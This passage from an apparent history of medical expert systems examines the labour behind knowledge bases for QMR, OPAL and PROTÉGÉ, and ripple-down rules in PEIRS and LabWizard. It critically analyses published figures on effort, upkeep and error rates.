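The project split in the mid-1980s. Pople continued with the new reasoning methods, while Miller and Myers kept the profiles unchanged and wrote a new program to use them, QMR, which ran on a personal computer. An INTERNIST-1 consultation had taken a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. With QMR, a doctor could get an answer to a narrower question, such as which diseases most resemble gout, in seconds. Whereas the Stanford group had kept MYCIN's inference engine and replaced the knowledge, the Pittsburgh group could keep the knowledge and replace the program because Myers had kept the profiles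 independent of the program that used them.

### Fifty person-years

In 1982, Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years of work. That seems low, because even at two weeks each, the reading for 500 profiles would take 1,000 weeks, or about 20 person-years, not counting seminars or testing. Either the early profiles took less time than the later description suggests, or the total leaves out some of the volunteers' work.

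By 2010, Miller estimated that building and maintaining the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 100,000 person-hours, nearly 150 times the 680 hours reported for SACON's first 170 rules. Most of the difference comes from the size of the subject. If the knowledge base contained about 600 profiles of 85 findings each, the average was about two hours per entry, including decades of upkeep.

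Myers's share of the work would be the hardest part to repeat. He was a senior professor with no competing duties, no worry about his next post, and enough prestige to attract a steady supply of unpaid labour. The students and residents were learning medicine as they read, as Blue-Box's students had, which helps explain why they volunteered. Another hospital that adopted the same procedure might not find volunteers or an expert in Myers's position.

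### Could other physicians write the same profile?

If the method depended on Myers, the knowledge base could not be maintained for long without him. In the late 1980s Nunzia Giuse, a physician who had started on the project as a volunteer, studied how contributors worked and where they made mistakes. She helped develop QMR-KAT, a program that guided contributors through a profile, with Miller and the computer scientist Dario Giuse. The program shortened the work by using the existing knowledge base to automate the more mechanical parts of the task (Giuse, Giuse and Miller, *QMR-KAT*, 1990).

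For each finding, the contributor entered the supporting articles, a rating from 1 to 5 of how well each article supported the finding, and the number of patients who had it, such as 15 of 31. QMR-KAT could average the counts and suggest a frequency. Later contributors could also check these entries, which they could not do with Myers's memory. A clinician still had to judge the evoking strength.

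In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction* (1993), Giuse, Giuse and colleagues then tested whether different people would produce the same profile. Seven board-certified internists, each at a different site, used QMR-KAT to profile acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. They worked independently, using the same 109 articles, published between 1906 and 1987.

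*Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction* reports that all seven physicians chose the same finding 78.6 times as often as chance would predict. Six of the seven did so 9.8 times as often, and five of the seven 1.6 times as often. The physicians were most likely to agree on findings that most patients with the abscess have. Those who relied on different articles from the rest also tended to choose different findings from the majority.

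The figure of 78.6 is easy to misread because seven people are very unlikely to agree unanimously by chance. If each physician had picked 40% of the possible findings at random, all seven would have picked a given finding about once in 600 times. Multiplying that by 78.6 gives unanimous agreement on about 13% of the findings. If each had picked 30%, the result would be less than 2%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show that the same multiple can correspond to very different amounts of overlap. The study establishes that the physicians were not choosing arbitrarily, but not that their seven profiles were interchangeable.

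Miller draws a stronger conclusion, that "arbitrary individuals" with standard methods and enough clinical expertise could be expected to produce the same descriptions. This is optimistic given the study's design. Everyone received the same articles, whereas ordinary contributors had to find their own, and the choice of articles mattered even within the shared set. The physicians profiled only one disease. They were probably also unusual contributors, since the paper's authors worked in seven cities and several belonged to departments of medical computing.

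Jackson-Smale (1994), in *Knowledge Processing*, admired the study's care but was taken aback by the labour involved. He estimated that the final profile, with more than 200 findings, had taken four to six person-months, and asked, "Where do we get the time to build knowledge bases in this way?" Most of that labour came from having seven people do the same job. Each spent about two and a half to four weeks on it, which is close to the usual time for a profile. His question still applies to anyone who wants several people to profile every disease independently as a check on quality.

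### The cost of keeping up

Myers had chosen knowledge that changes slowly. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1% to 3% a year, while views on the best treatment go out of date within a few years. A system that recommended drugs, as MYCIN did, would need to be revised much more often.

In *Evaluation of long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge base*, Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) asked five physicians who had not helped to build the original knowledge base to update a total of 15 profiles. A review group corrected each update, and the researchers compared the final version with the old one. The process altered 16% of all entries, or about 14 in a profile of average length. At Miller's rate, that many changes would take between five and sixteen years to accumulate.

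Profiles varied widely around the average, and in one the changes affected 95% of the entries. The most common changes were revised frequencies and new entries. Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms or physical examination results, as one would expect when hospitals keep acquiring new tests. New evidence was the main reason for changes, but the physicians cited articles from as far back as 1944, so some of the additions may have corrected old oversights.

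The project's policy was to redo the literature review for each disease every five to ten years. Even if each review took only two weeks and was repeated every ten years, 600 profiles would require 120 weeks of reading a year, or more than two people working full-time. This yearly work is u in the formula introduced earlier. Over 25 years it would total about 60 person-years, more than Miller's estimate for the whole knowledge base, so the team probably could not keep to its schedule for every disease.

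Van Ginneken concluded that research groups rarely have the resources for such upkeep and that professional medical organisations should take it on. Research funders had little interest in paying for the upkeep because by then it counted as continuing development rather than research. In 1990 a member of the team left the university to found a company that sold QMR, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, which Miller attributed to inadequate training for the doctors who bought the program. By 2010 QMR was no longer on the market.

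## How OPAL let cancer specialists enter treatment plans themselves

Cancer treatment plans go out of date much faster than Myers's disease profiles because hospitals are always testing new plans. The Stanford group's program for handling these plans was ONCOCIN, whose rules Suwa and colleagues checked for gaps. The group soon wanted a way to produce new knowledge bases without spending weeks on each.

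### A knowledge base for every protocol

In the early 1980s nobody knew the best treatment for most cancers, so cancer centres treated many patients within formal experiments. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that each experiment compared two or more treatments for one kind of tumour and assigned eligible patients to them at random. A protocol, a document often 40 to 60 pages long, specified the treatments and the data that doctors had to collect. A treatment could involve as many as eight to ten drugs, together or in sequence, and sometimes surgery or radiation as well. A major centre might use 30 to 60 protocols, and one doctor could have patients on any of them.

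Clinics tried to keep the protocol documents at hand, but busy doctors often worked from memory. Some patients got too much or too little treatment because their doctor could not remember or find a detail, or because the protocol did not cover the problem.

The team designed ONCOCIN for doctors to use in the clinic itself. After examining a patient, the doctor entered the findings and test results at a terminal, and the program recommended drug doses, further tests and the time of the next visit. The doctor could accept the advice or change it. Programs built with EMYCIN gave advice about a single moment, whereas chemotherapy, or drug treatment for cancer, lasts for months, and the right dose depends on what happened at earlier visits. The team therefore wrote most of ONCOCIN from scratch, although it kept MYCIN's style of rule. One of the rules reads, in plainer English:

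*If the patient is starting the first cycle of MOPP or PAVe since a cycle was broken off, and the blood counts do not call for a lower dose, then give 75% of the previous dose.*

MOPP and PAVe are drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The rule does not apply to a lung-cancer patient on other drugs, and another Hodgkin's trial might use a different percentage. ONCOCIN's inference engine could stay the same from one protocol to the next, but the drugs, doses, order and exceptions all changed, so each protocol needed its own knowledge base.

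The subject attracted Shortliffe's team partly because much of the knowledge was already written down in protocols, and the team had learned from MYCIN how hard it was to enlist specialists. Turning the protocols into rules still raised many questions, and the team depended on Stanford's oncologists, or cancer specialists, to answer them. The first version, which the team installed for preliminary use in May 1981 after about two years' work, kept to what the protocols contained. It left out other factors that rely on expert judgement, according to Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues' *ONCOCIN* (1981).

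The team was pleased that the most complex protocol at Stanford, for a type of lung cancer, took only a month to encode. But even if the average protocol took half as long, a centre with 40 protocols would need 20 months to encode them all, and some of the trials would probably have closed by then.

### Changing a dose when bilirubin is high

The group's tool, OPAL, put Musen's modelling view of knowledge acquisition into practice. Engineers developed a single general model of how oncologists give chemotherapy, in which patients receive groups of drugs and doctors alter the treatment when a patient's condition changes. They built this model into forms, menus and diagrams, and physicians supplied the details that differed between protocols.

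Musen prints the form for laboratory tests, with an example in which a physician is describing VAM, a drug combination that includes Adriamycin. Bilirubin is a yellow waste product that the liver removes from the blood, so a high level can mean the liver is working poorly. The liver also clears Adriamycin, so a normally safe dose may harm a patient whose liver is failing.

The physician picks bilirubin from a list of tests on the screen and specifies a level above 2.0 milligrams per decilitre. The form is already set to Adriamycin within VAM, so the entry will apply only there. A menu then offers the actions that the engineers have allowed for. The physician can withhold the drug, substitute another, order a test, delay treatment or take the patient off the protocol, among other things. Suppose the physician decides to halve the dose (the figure is invented). OPAL turns the entry into the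 equivalent of this rule:

*If the patient is due to receive Adriamycin as part of VAM, and the bilirubin is above 2.0 milligrams per decilitre, then give 50% of the standard dose.*

The physician makes a few choices and never sees the rule. Without OPAL, an engineer would have had to ask the oncologist which drugs the change applied to, then write the change in a form the inference engine could use. With OPAL, the engineers had defined how a dose reduction works before any physician used the program.

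Physicians entered individual facts on forms, but they used OPAL's flowchart language to specify the order of treatments in a protocol. They dragged icons for drug treatment and radiation into place and joined them with arrows. In Musen's example, the patient receives one course of the drug combination VAM, then repeated courses of another, POCC, until the cancer has responded completely. OPAL translated the forms and the finished diagram into a knowledge base that ONCOCIN could run.

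In 1986 alone, physicians used OPAL to enter 36 treatment plans. Each took a few hours or days, whereas engineers and oncologists working together had typically needed several weeks.

Nobody tested this difference in a controlled comparison. Musen writes that once OPAL was in routine use, the engineers were "unenthusiastic, to say the least" about encoding plans by hand for an experiment. His figures therefore compare different plans at different times, and he helped build the tool. Even so, easier plans alone can't explain a drop from weeks to days. Musen also cites a validation study by Shwe, Tu and Fagan (1989) in which knowledge bases made with OPAL performed at the level of experts.

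Musen saw no reason to worry that the physicians were giving reconstructed accounts of their reasoning, because they were entering doses and sequences, which had never been tacit. This argument is convincing, but it also limits what OPAL can be said to have achieved. The people who designed each trial had already argued over the doses and written them down, so much of the elicitation was done before anyone opened the program. OPAL greatly reduced the work of translating stated knowledge into rules, but it did little for specialists who could not state what they knew.

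### Fifty-four plans to break even

OPAL took 3.5 person-years to build, and nobody could enter a plan until it was finished. That is a very large M in the sum introduced earlier, and the group accepted it so that each later plan would take little work to enter.

To find the point at which the investment paid off, assume that a person works 46 weeks a year and that OPAL saved three person-weeks on each plan. Then:

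Work to build OPAL = 3.5 × 46 = 161 person-weeks

Plans needed to recover it = 161 / 3 = 53.7, or 54 plans

At the 1986 rate, physicians would have reached 54 plans in 18 months. The answer depends heavily on the saving, which Musen's "several weeks" leaves open:

| Person-weeks saved per plan | Plans to break even | Time at 36 plans a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 27 months |
| 3 | 54 | 18 months |
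| 5 | 33 | 11 months |

The saving could be larger if "several weeks" meant several weeks each for an engineer and an oncologist. But the calculation leaves out OPAL's considerable upkeep, since the engineers had to reprogram the tool whenever they changed their model of cancer treatment. At three weeks saved per plan, a hospital that started only five or six new protocols a year would need about a decade to recover the time spent building OPAL, unless it could share the tool with other hospitals.

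The calculation also combines engineers' hours with oncologists'. Musen does not divide the 3.5 person-years between the two, but most of the work was programming, so engineers presumably did most of it. As an invented example, suppose that encoding a plan by hand took an engineer 120 hours and an oncologist 15, and that with OPAL the oncologist spent the same 15 hours working alone at the screen. OPAL would then save 120 hours of engineering time per plan, or three 40-hour weeks, and the project would break even at 54 plans. The oncologist would save no time, however many plans were entered. If entering a plan took the oncologist three full days instead, OPAL would take more of the oncologist's time than the old method.

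Having oncologists enter treatment plans themselves may still be worthwhile. An oncologist working alone can stop to see a patient and resume in the evening, without arranging meetings or waiting for an engineer. But before deciding, a hospital short of oncologists would need to know how many hours oncologists and engineers spend under each approach, and the published figures do not include this.

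### PROTÉGÉ, a tool for making tools

OPAL worked only for cancer treatment. Building a similar tool for another subject would have meant starting again, and Musen came to see developing such tools as another bottleneck. Part of the problem was that OPAL's model of cancer treatment was scattered through the program's code, so engineers who wanted to change an assumption had to find every line that relied on it.

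In 1987 Musen built PROTÉGÉ, which generated tools like OPAL from task models that engineers described on forms. He designed it for expert systems that work by skeletal-plan refinement. Such a system starts with the outline of a plan and adds detail to each part until it has instructions that someone can carry out.

Engineers had to describe three things: the parts that make up a plan, the actions that can alter it, and the data that might call for an alteration. Musen's example is a tool called HTN, for drug trials in patients with high blood pressure. The engineers specified that a plan consists of tablets, tests and waiting periods. They listed the attributes of a tablet, such as its dose and how often the patient takes it, and decided for each attribute where its value should come from:

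| Attribute of a tablet | Who or what supplies the value | When |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The engineer, who enters "oral" for all tablets | While describing the task model |
| Initial dose | The physician, for each drug | While entering a particular trial |
| Current dose | The expert system, using its rules | At each patient visit |

A wrong decision here can cause trouble later. For example, if the engineers had entered one initial dose for all tablets, a physician using HTN could not have entered a different dose for a stronger drug.

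From this description, PROTÉGÉ produced the blank forms and a flowchart language with icons for a tablet, a test and a wait. A physician could then describe a particular trial without an engineer's help. In Musen's example, patients take a placebo for three visits and an active drug for several more, then stop all medication so that doctors can watch for withdrawal effects. On another form, the physician specifies that the doctor should increase the dose if the patient's diastolic pressure, the lower of the two blood-pressure readings, is above 90 while sitting.

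PROTÉGÉ generated HTN after a few days' work. It also took about that long to generate p-OPAL, which did everything OPAL did. OPAL had taken many months to program.

If one person-week is enough to build a tool that saves three person-weeks on every plan, the first plan recovers the time spent building it. But the engineers who made p-OPAL were copying a model that the group had worked out over several years. High blood pressure was a new subject, though a simpler one, as Musen acknowledges. The few days therefore cover only the work of describing a task model that somebody already understood. For a new and difficult subject, engineers and specialists would first have to work out the model together through interviews and cases, which Musen calls "traditional techniques". If that took them 12 person-weeks, and describing the model took one more, it would take five plans to recover the time.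 These figures are invented, and they leave out the time spent building PROTÉGÉ.

With PROTÉGÉ, engineers still had to help specialists build the model, and specialists still had to supply the content of each plan. But engineers no longer had to program the forms or sit with the specialist through every entry.

The method also had a narrow range. Gennari, Musen and colleagues write in *The Evolution of Protégé* that the first version of Protégé was limited to well-understood medical problems that skeletal planning could solve. It would not have suited the diagnosis of anaemia, for example, where the program has to choose among causes rather than fill in a plan. The Stanford group removed this restriction in later versions, and hundreds of people and research groups used Protégé-2000 as a general tool for building knowledge bases.

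### What the forms could not express

A form accepts only the kinds of answer its designers expected. Eriksson and Musen (1993) write in *Conceptual models for automatic generation of knowledge-acquisition tools* that form-based programs take in knowledge "according to a model predefined by the tool developers". Musen describes OPAL's model as a closed world. Physicians could add a drug the engineers had never heard of, because the model had a place for drugs, but they could not add a kind of thing the model did not already include.

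Suppose the engineers had modelled only drugs and radiation, and in a new trial doctors removed some of the patient's bone marrow before treatment and returned it afterwards. The physician would have no icon for either step. The safe response would be to call an engineer, but a physician in a hurry might enter the marrow's return as a drug. The knowledge base would then look complete but apply the wrong rules to that step.

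Users can misunderstand even a menu choice. An oncologist who selects "delay", for example, has to mean what the engineers meant by it, whether that is postponing one drug or the whole cycle. Musen recognised that users had to understand and agree to these definitions, but he thought OPAL avoided most of these difficulties because cancer treatment is highly standardised and the forms used oncologists' everyday terms. Few other parts of medicine are as uniform, and a menu probably could not have captured the watchful waiting of the infectious-disease specialists whom Islam and colleagues interviewed.

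When the model fell short, PROTÉGÉ made it much easier to repair, because the engineers could edit the description and generate the tool again. But physicians might already have entered dozens of plans under the old model. Gennari and colleagues encountered this problem with PROTÉGÉ's successor, Protégé-II, where changing the definition of a concept could delete or invalidate what specialists had already entered about it. Builders therefore had a strong reason to get the task model right before the specialists began, although entering real plans is one of the best ways to find its flaws.

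Specialists might have avoided these problems by creating the model themselves, but the evidence for this is thin and mostly discouraging. Musen relays a 1989 report by Kitto on KNACK, a tool for building expert systems that produce reports. When specialists used KNACK without knowledge engineers, their inability to model the task was a major obstacle. They found it much easier to add content to models that knowledge engineers had helped develop. Musen's account predicts this pattern, and TEIRESIAS, which also assumed a finished framework, had run into the same limit. However, Musen mentions that mechanical engineers used a tool called SALT to develop a program that configures lifts for new buildings. People trained in design may be better placed than doctors to describe a procedure from start to finish.

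ROGET, a tool for building diagnostic systems, used words such as "problems" and "causes" in precise technical senses, and a user who took them in their everyday senses could easily build a model that did not work. OPAL's vocabulary was narrower and already familiar to oncologists. Musen describes a direct trade-off in which a more general tool covers more subjects but gives its users less guidance.

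### The hours it took to learn such a tool

Musen reported how quickly physicians entered plans, but not how long they took to learn OPAL. In *Evaluation of a temporal-abstraction knowledge acquisition tool*, Shahar and colleagues (1999) measured both entry speed and learning time for a later tool they had designed with Protégé. Three physicians and three knowledge engineers took part.

The tool collected knowledge for RÉSUMÉ, a program that turns a series of dated measurements into descriptions a doctor can use. Given six platelet counts over a month, for example, it might report three weeks of moderately low platelets. The program needs a definition of "moderately low" for that kind of patient, and a limit on how far apart two low readings can be and still count as one episode.

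The participants entered knowledge about children's growth, diabetes, and the care of patients on cancer and AIDS protocols. The hours for learning cover both groups, and those for entry are the physicians':

| Stage | Range in hours | Median in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how RÉSUMÉ works | 6 to 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Learning to use the tool | 2 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Entering knowledge about children's growth | 2 to 20 | 3 |
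| Entering knowledge about diabetes | 6 and 12 | Not given |
| Entering knowledge about care under protocols | 5 to 60 | 10 |

Participants typically spent about 20 hours preparing before they entered anything. They learned the interface quickly and spent most of the time learning what RÉSUMÉ would do with their answers. MYCIN's physicians had similarly needed to learn how the program used their rules. Specialists evidently need some of this preparation even when the form is well designed.

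Everyone entered the same knowledge faster the second time, by a median factor of three and in one case by a factor of 25. Some of this gain must have come from already knowing the answers, so a physician moving on to a new subject should expect less. The engineers' first attempts took about as long as the physicians' second ones, which suggests that inexperience with such tools slowed the physicians, but only temporarily.

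The results were accurate, as RÉSUMÉ produced almost identical descriptions from this knowledge and from a version that experienced engineers had typed in as text files. But somebody had already elicited all the knowledge, so the participants only had to enter it. Shahar and colleagues tested the same part of the work that OPAL had made easier, and the hours in the table exclude the interviews or reading that came first. With six participants, one slow person could also widen a range considerably, which may explain the 60 hours.

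Twenty hours of preparation is hard to justify for a diabetes specialist who will use the tool to build only one knowledge base. PUFF's lung physiologist had supplied an entire set of rules in less than 50 hours by talking to engineers, with no tool to learn. The preparation makes more sense for an oncologist who enters a dozen protocols, because it adds less than two hours to each.

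## How pathologists add rules during routine work in PEIRS and LabWizard

Using OPAL still took oncologists away from their patients for hours at a time. After several frustrating years of maintaining a conventional expert system, researchers in Sydney developed a way for specialists to write rules during their routine work.

### Maintaining GARVAN-ES1

The Garvan Institute of Medical Research built GARVAN-ES1 to add comments to thyroid test reports, so that family doctors would know what the results meant for their patients. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, notes that it was among the first medical expert systems in routine use, and that its builders maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, describe a system that interpreted about 6,000 reports a year, grew to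 some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and became hard to maintain.

The rules interfered with one another. In a conventional system, an engineer who finds a wrong comment usually edits the rule that produced it. The edited rule may then stop applying to patients for whom it had given correct comments, so the engineer has to change another rule to cover them. GARVAN-ES1's builders could add only about two rules a day, or one every four hours in an eight-hour day. SACON's builders averaged the same rate, although they had started from nothing. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites the GARVAN-ES1 team's experience that there was always one more essential change to make, even though the subject was stable.

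Paul Compton, one of the researchers, and his colleague Jansen traced the trouble to the way specialists explain their decisions. They argued that experts "never report on how they reach a decision" and instead justify why it is correct, and that the justification depends on the audience. For example, a pathologist who thinks a patient's thyroid is underactive might point to one result when a colleague suspects an overactive thyroid, and to another when a student thinks the patient is healthy. Both reasons are sound in their context, but problems start when an engineer turns one of them into a rule for every patient.

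Musen wanted engineers and specialists to get beyond specialists' justifications of their conclusions by building a model together, while Compton and Jansen accepted the justifications and tried to store the context in which each was given. Their claim that experts never explain how they reach a judgement is probably too strong, given later research on introspection, but their method does not depend on it. The specialist only has to point to something in a report that makes the proposed comment wrong.

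### Three corrections to a thyroid system

Compton and Jansen called the method ripple-down rules. The knowledge base starts with only a default rule, which applies to every patient and makes no comment. A pathologist reads reports as they come from the laboratory, each with any comment the system proposes, and releases the report if the comment is right. Otherwise, the pathologist types a better comment and selects the findings in the report that justify it. The program turns the comment and findings into a new rule and attaches it, as an exception, to the rule that produced the wrong comment. Nobody edits or deletes an old rule. The program also stores the report that prompted each new rule as that rule's cornerstone case.

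An invented example shows how this works. TSH is a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a high level usually means the thyroid is making too little thyroxine, its own hormone.

The system proposes no comment on a report for a 45-year-old woman with a high TSH and low thyroxine. The pathologist types "Results suggest an underactive thyroid" and selects the high TSH as the reason. The comment and its reason become Rule 1, and the woman's report becomes the rule's cornerstone case.

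The next report that needs correcting is for a man of 60 with a high TSH and normal thyroxine, whose doctor has noted that he takes thyroxine tablets. Rule 1 applies, so the system suggests an underactive thyroid, which his doctor already knows about. The pathologist writes instead that the dose may be too low or that the patient may be missing tablets, and again selects the high TSH as the condition for the new rule. The program rejects this choice because the woman's TSH was also high, so the new rule would replace her correct comment. It lists the differences between the two reports, which are age, sex, thyroxine level and the tablets. The pathologist selects the tablets, and the program adds Rule 2 beneath Rule 1.

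Later, a 52-year-old woman has a high TSH two weeks after starting thyroxine tablets. Rules 1 and 2 both apply to her, so the system suggests that her dose may be too low. But TSH takes about six weeks to settle after treatment begins, so the pathologist writes that it is too early to judge. Unlike the man, she started treatment recently, and the pathologist makes this the condition of Rule 3.

| Rule | When the program tests it | Condition | Comment | Cornerstone case |
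|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Always | None | None | None |
| 1 | After the default | TSH is high | Results suggest an underactive thyroid | Woman, 45 |
| 2 | Only if Rule 1 applies | Patient takes thyroxine | Dose may be too low, or patient may be missing tablets | Man, 60 |
| 3 | Only if Rule 2 applies | Treatment began less than six weeks ago | Too early to judge the dose | Woman, 52 |

Each new report passes down from the top, and the last rule that applies supplies the comment.

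Ordinary rules could produce the same advice, but an engineer would have to add "and the patient does not take thyroxine" to Rule 1 and "and treatment began at least six weeks ago" to Rule 2. After years of such exceptions, Rule 1 might have a dozen conditions, whereas in the ripple-down version it still has one. Rule 3 also can affect only patients who take thyroxine, so the pathologist had to consider only one earlier report when adding it.

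Rule 1 is still too general. Some patients recovering from a severe illness have a temporarily raised TSH and a healthy thyroid, and the system will keep giving their doctors the wrong comment until a pathologist sees such a report and objects. Similarly, the haematologist who forgot that inflammation raises ferritin would come across the exception only when the woman with rheumatoid arthritis had a blood test.

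### Choosing the difference

Gaines and Compton work through a correction from the real thyroid data. The new patient's record differed from the cornerstone case in three ways: it listed her as sick, did not list her as ovulatory, and contained an extra entry for a borderline-high TSH. Any one of these differences would have distinguished the two cases. The new rule tested for sickness, but the program would also have accepted a condition based on ovulatory status.

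In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton tested how much this choice matters by replacing the specialist with a program. They first derived rules by induction from each of three sets of stored cases, including GARVAN-ES1's. The simulated expert then started with an empty ripple-down system and corrected it case by case, using the induced rules to help choose differences. The finished systems made about as many errors on held-back cases as rule induction did, except when the simulated expert chose differences at random. Although the cornerstone check protects earlier comments, it does not ensure that a new rule is sensible.

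Kang and colleagues point out that the simulated experts were weaker than real ones in some respects. The simulated experts also had an advantage, because the rules that guided them came from all the cases, including those held back for the test.

### PEIRS at St Vincent's Hospital

Rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 gave the first indication of how quickly rules could be added. Gaines and Compton report that the new version needed about 550 simpler rules, and that its builders added ten an hour, up from two a day. At that rate, the whole knowledge base would take about 55 hours to build. However, the builders already knew what the system should conclude and had thousands of past reports to test it on.

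PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, covered blood gases and other tests as well as thyroid tests. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes its use at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. The chemical pathology laboratory, which analyses blood and other body fluids, issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. A pathologist checked each comment.

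In nine months of operation PEIRS acquired more than 950 rules. One staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of routine duties, without programming or extra staff. The pathologist had written about 200 rules before routine use began and, if the 950 include those, then added about four per working day. The total eventually reached about 2,000. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* identifies the rule-writer as a registrar, a doctor still training in the specialty, so PEIRS may have relied on a junior doctor's judgement, as Blue-Box did.

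An engineer still had to do the initial data modelling that Kang and colleagues mention, which meant deciding what a report contained and what a rule could refer to. PEIRS gave the pathologist the patient's last five sets of results and functions such as the average, the maximum and the net change. Without these, the pathologist could not have written a rule about a TSH that was falling from one visit to the next. This preparation is part of M in the sum introduced earlier, and the published rates for adding rules do not include it.

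PEIRS could reach only one conclusion per report. Suppose a laboratory has five thyroid comments and four cholesterol comments, and a patient may need one of each. The pathologist would have to write separate rules for many of the 20 combinations. The group's next version let several rules comment on the same report, so the pathologist could write the nine comments separately.

This freedom complicated checking, because a new rule might now affect many earlier reports. The program shows the pathologist one cornerstone case at a time. The pathologist selects a difference, and the program discards every stored case that the difference rules out, then shows another if any remain. Richards reports that two or three cases are usually enough. If two rules produce the same wrong comment, commercial versions can apply the pathologist's correction to both.

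PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it reports or receive its comments. The pathologists had solved the problem of maintaining the rules, but they did not control the connection that PEIRS depended on.

### What 77 seconds per rule includes

Members of the PEIRS group and other associates founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to laboratories. Its product was LabWizard, later renamed RippleDown. *Promise versus practice of expert systems* (Skjei, 2000) describes a test site in Perth that processed more than 3,500 samples a day. A few pathologists and laboratory scientists there had spent about 18 months developing some 16 knowledge bases, on subjects from diabetes to anaemia.

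The best-known usage figures come from a very large private practice with laboratories across Australia and in Asia, where the software logged all activity. The logs cover 29 months. The University of New South Wales' *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides, gives the totals as 6,302,456 cases, 16,558 rules and 353 hours:

353 × 3,600 / 16,558 = 77 seconds per rule

353 / 29 = 12 hours a month

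The same number of rules would have taken 8 to 33 person-years at the one to four hours per rule reported for CLOT and SACON.

Much of this gap arises because the two times cover different work. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains that a pathologist who decides to add a rule has already noticed the feature that justifies it, and only has to select it on the screen. The 77 seconds therefore exclude reading the report, recognising that the comment is wrong and deciding what to tell the family doctor. SACON's four hours per rule included the time its expert spent working out what the rules should be.

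Reading reports might add roughly 14 minutes per rule, 11 times the logged figure. The practice interpreted about 381 reports for every rule added. If staff read 14.6% of them, the share checked in a later survey of 12 laboratories, they read about 56 reports per rule. The estimate allows 15 seconds per report, a figure chosen only for illustration. A laboratory whose pathologists read reports anyway can reasonably leave this time out, but a hospital that had to introduce the reading to get the rules would have to count it.

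The number of rules is also a poor measure for comparing laboratories, because it doesn't show why one wrote more than another. Suppose two laboratories use the software in the same field, and one writes 9,000 rules and the other 1,000. At 77 seconds per rule, that would take about 193 hours and 21 hours. The first laboratory might have written finer comments or seen more varied patients, or its pathologists might have corrected similar mistakes repeatedly.

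*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The total, under 100 hours, covers both construction and maintenance, because they are the same activity in this method. Even if the pathologists had actually spent several times as long, that would still be less specialist time than most of the projects described so far required.

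The people who published the logs held shares in the company or worked for it. The software recorded the times automatically, which leaves little room for optimistic estimates, but the developers chose which laboratory to report and what to count. The slides cover seven of the practice's 20 knowledge bases.

### Counting edits as errors

The logs also provided the main evidence that the comments were right, because the developers could count how often staff changed a comment before releasing the report. One such figure, labelled "Error (?) rate" in the lecture slides, is an uncertain measure of error.

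Compton (2013), in *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®*, a paper published by the vendor, analyses more than 7.5 million reports from 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories. Once a comment has proved reliable, a pathologist can allow the software to release reports carrying it without a check. The pathologist also sets what proportion the software should hold back at random for someone to read. For every 100,000 reports, Compton's percentages imply the following:

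| What happened to the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Released without anyone reading it | 85,400 |
| Checked by staff | 14,600 |
| Checked and changed | About 1,400 |
| Changed, and led to a new rule | About 50 |

Compton concludes that the system gives appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases. That figure counts every unread report as correct. If 1% of the unread comments were wrong, there would be another 854 errors, but the number of edits would not change. The reports held back at random could help estimate the true rate, but Compton gives no separate figure for them.

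The number of edits can also overstate the number of errors. Staff may change only the wording, or delete a note that the system had addressed to them rather than to the family doctor. Senior trainees, by some accounts, like to personalize comments. Compton therefore prefers to count the edits that led to a new rule, about 3.5% of the total. But a busy pathologist may correct a wrong comment without writing a rule, so this count may be too low.

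In one knowledge base, edits fell to zero although nobody had added more rules. Compton suggests that staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making. They may also have begun to read the reports less carefully, which would produce the same log. By contrast, staff at a laboratory that interprets bone-density scans read every report, and they wrote rules for 53% of those they changed. The proportion evidently depends heavily on local habits.

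A low error rate also means less when most patients are healthy. In the thyroid data that Kang and colleagues used, 77.3% of cases needed no diagnosis, so a system with no rules would have been right about all of those. In a stronger test, outside pathologists would judge the comments on a random sample of abnormal reports, including unread ones, without knowing where the comments came from, much as Yu and colleagues had outside experts do for MYCIN.

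### Evidence from outside the company

Richards cites an early survey by the Illawarra Regional Information Service as independent evidence that the comments were valuable to family doctors, but does not give its results. She also notes that the knowledge bases kept growing after the company began charging for each use. Laboratories were presumably getting something they wanted, which could have been accuracy, speed or customer loyalty.

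A 2016 study by Bender and colleagues comes closer to measuring a benefit to patients. It reported that laboratory comments suggesting referral to a specialist increased detection of familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol. This is evidence for well-chosen comments in general, whether a person or a program writes them. The study is also not entirely independent, because one co-author is G. Edwards, apparently the pathologist Glenn Edwards who was running Pacific Knowledge Systems in 2000.

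Other groups have also used the method. In *Medical Prognosis Generation from General Blood Test Results*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2016) used it in South Korea to turn pathologists' knowledge of blood tests into a knowledge base, alongside a second approach based on machine learning. Jelinek and Elias (2023) explored it for type 2 diabetes and compared it with machine learning. Commercial use has also grown, and the company, which became Beamtree in 2021, has claimed more than 90 sites, over 800 knowledge bases and 28 million patient reports a year.

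The method has spread mainly through people who already knew it. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that in every industrial use its author knew of except one, a key person had worked with ripple-down rules before. The book's explanation, which may be right, is that the technique is hard to appreciate without trying it. This pattern also means that most of the success stories come from enthusiasts, and a laboratory without one might do less well.

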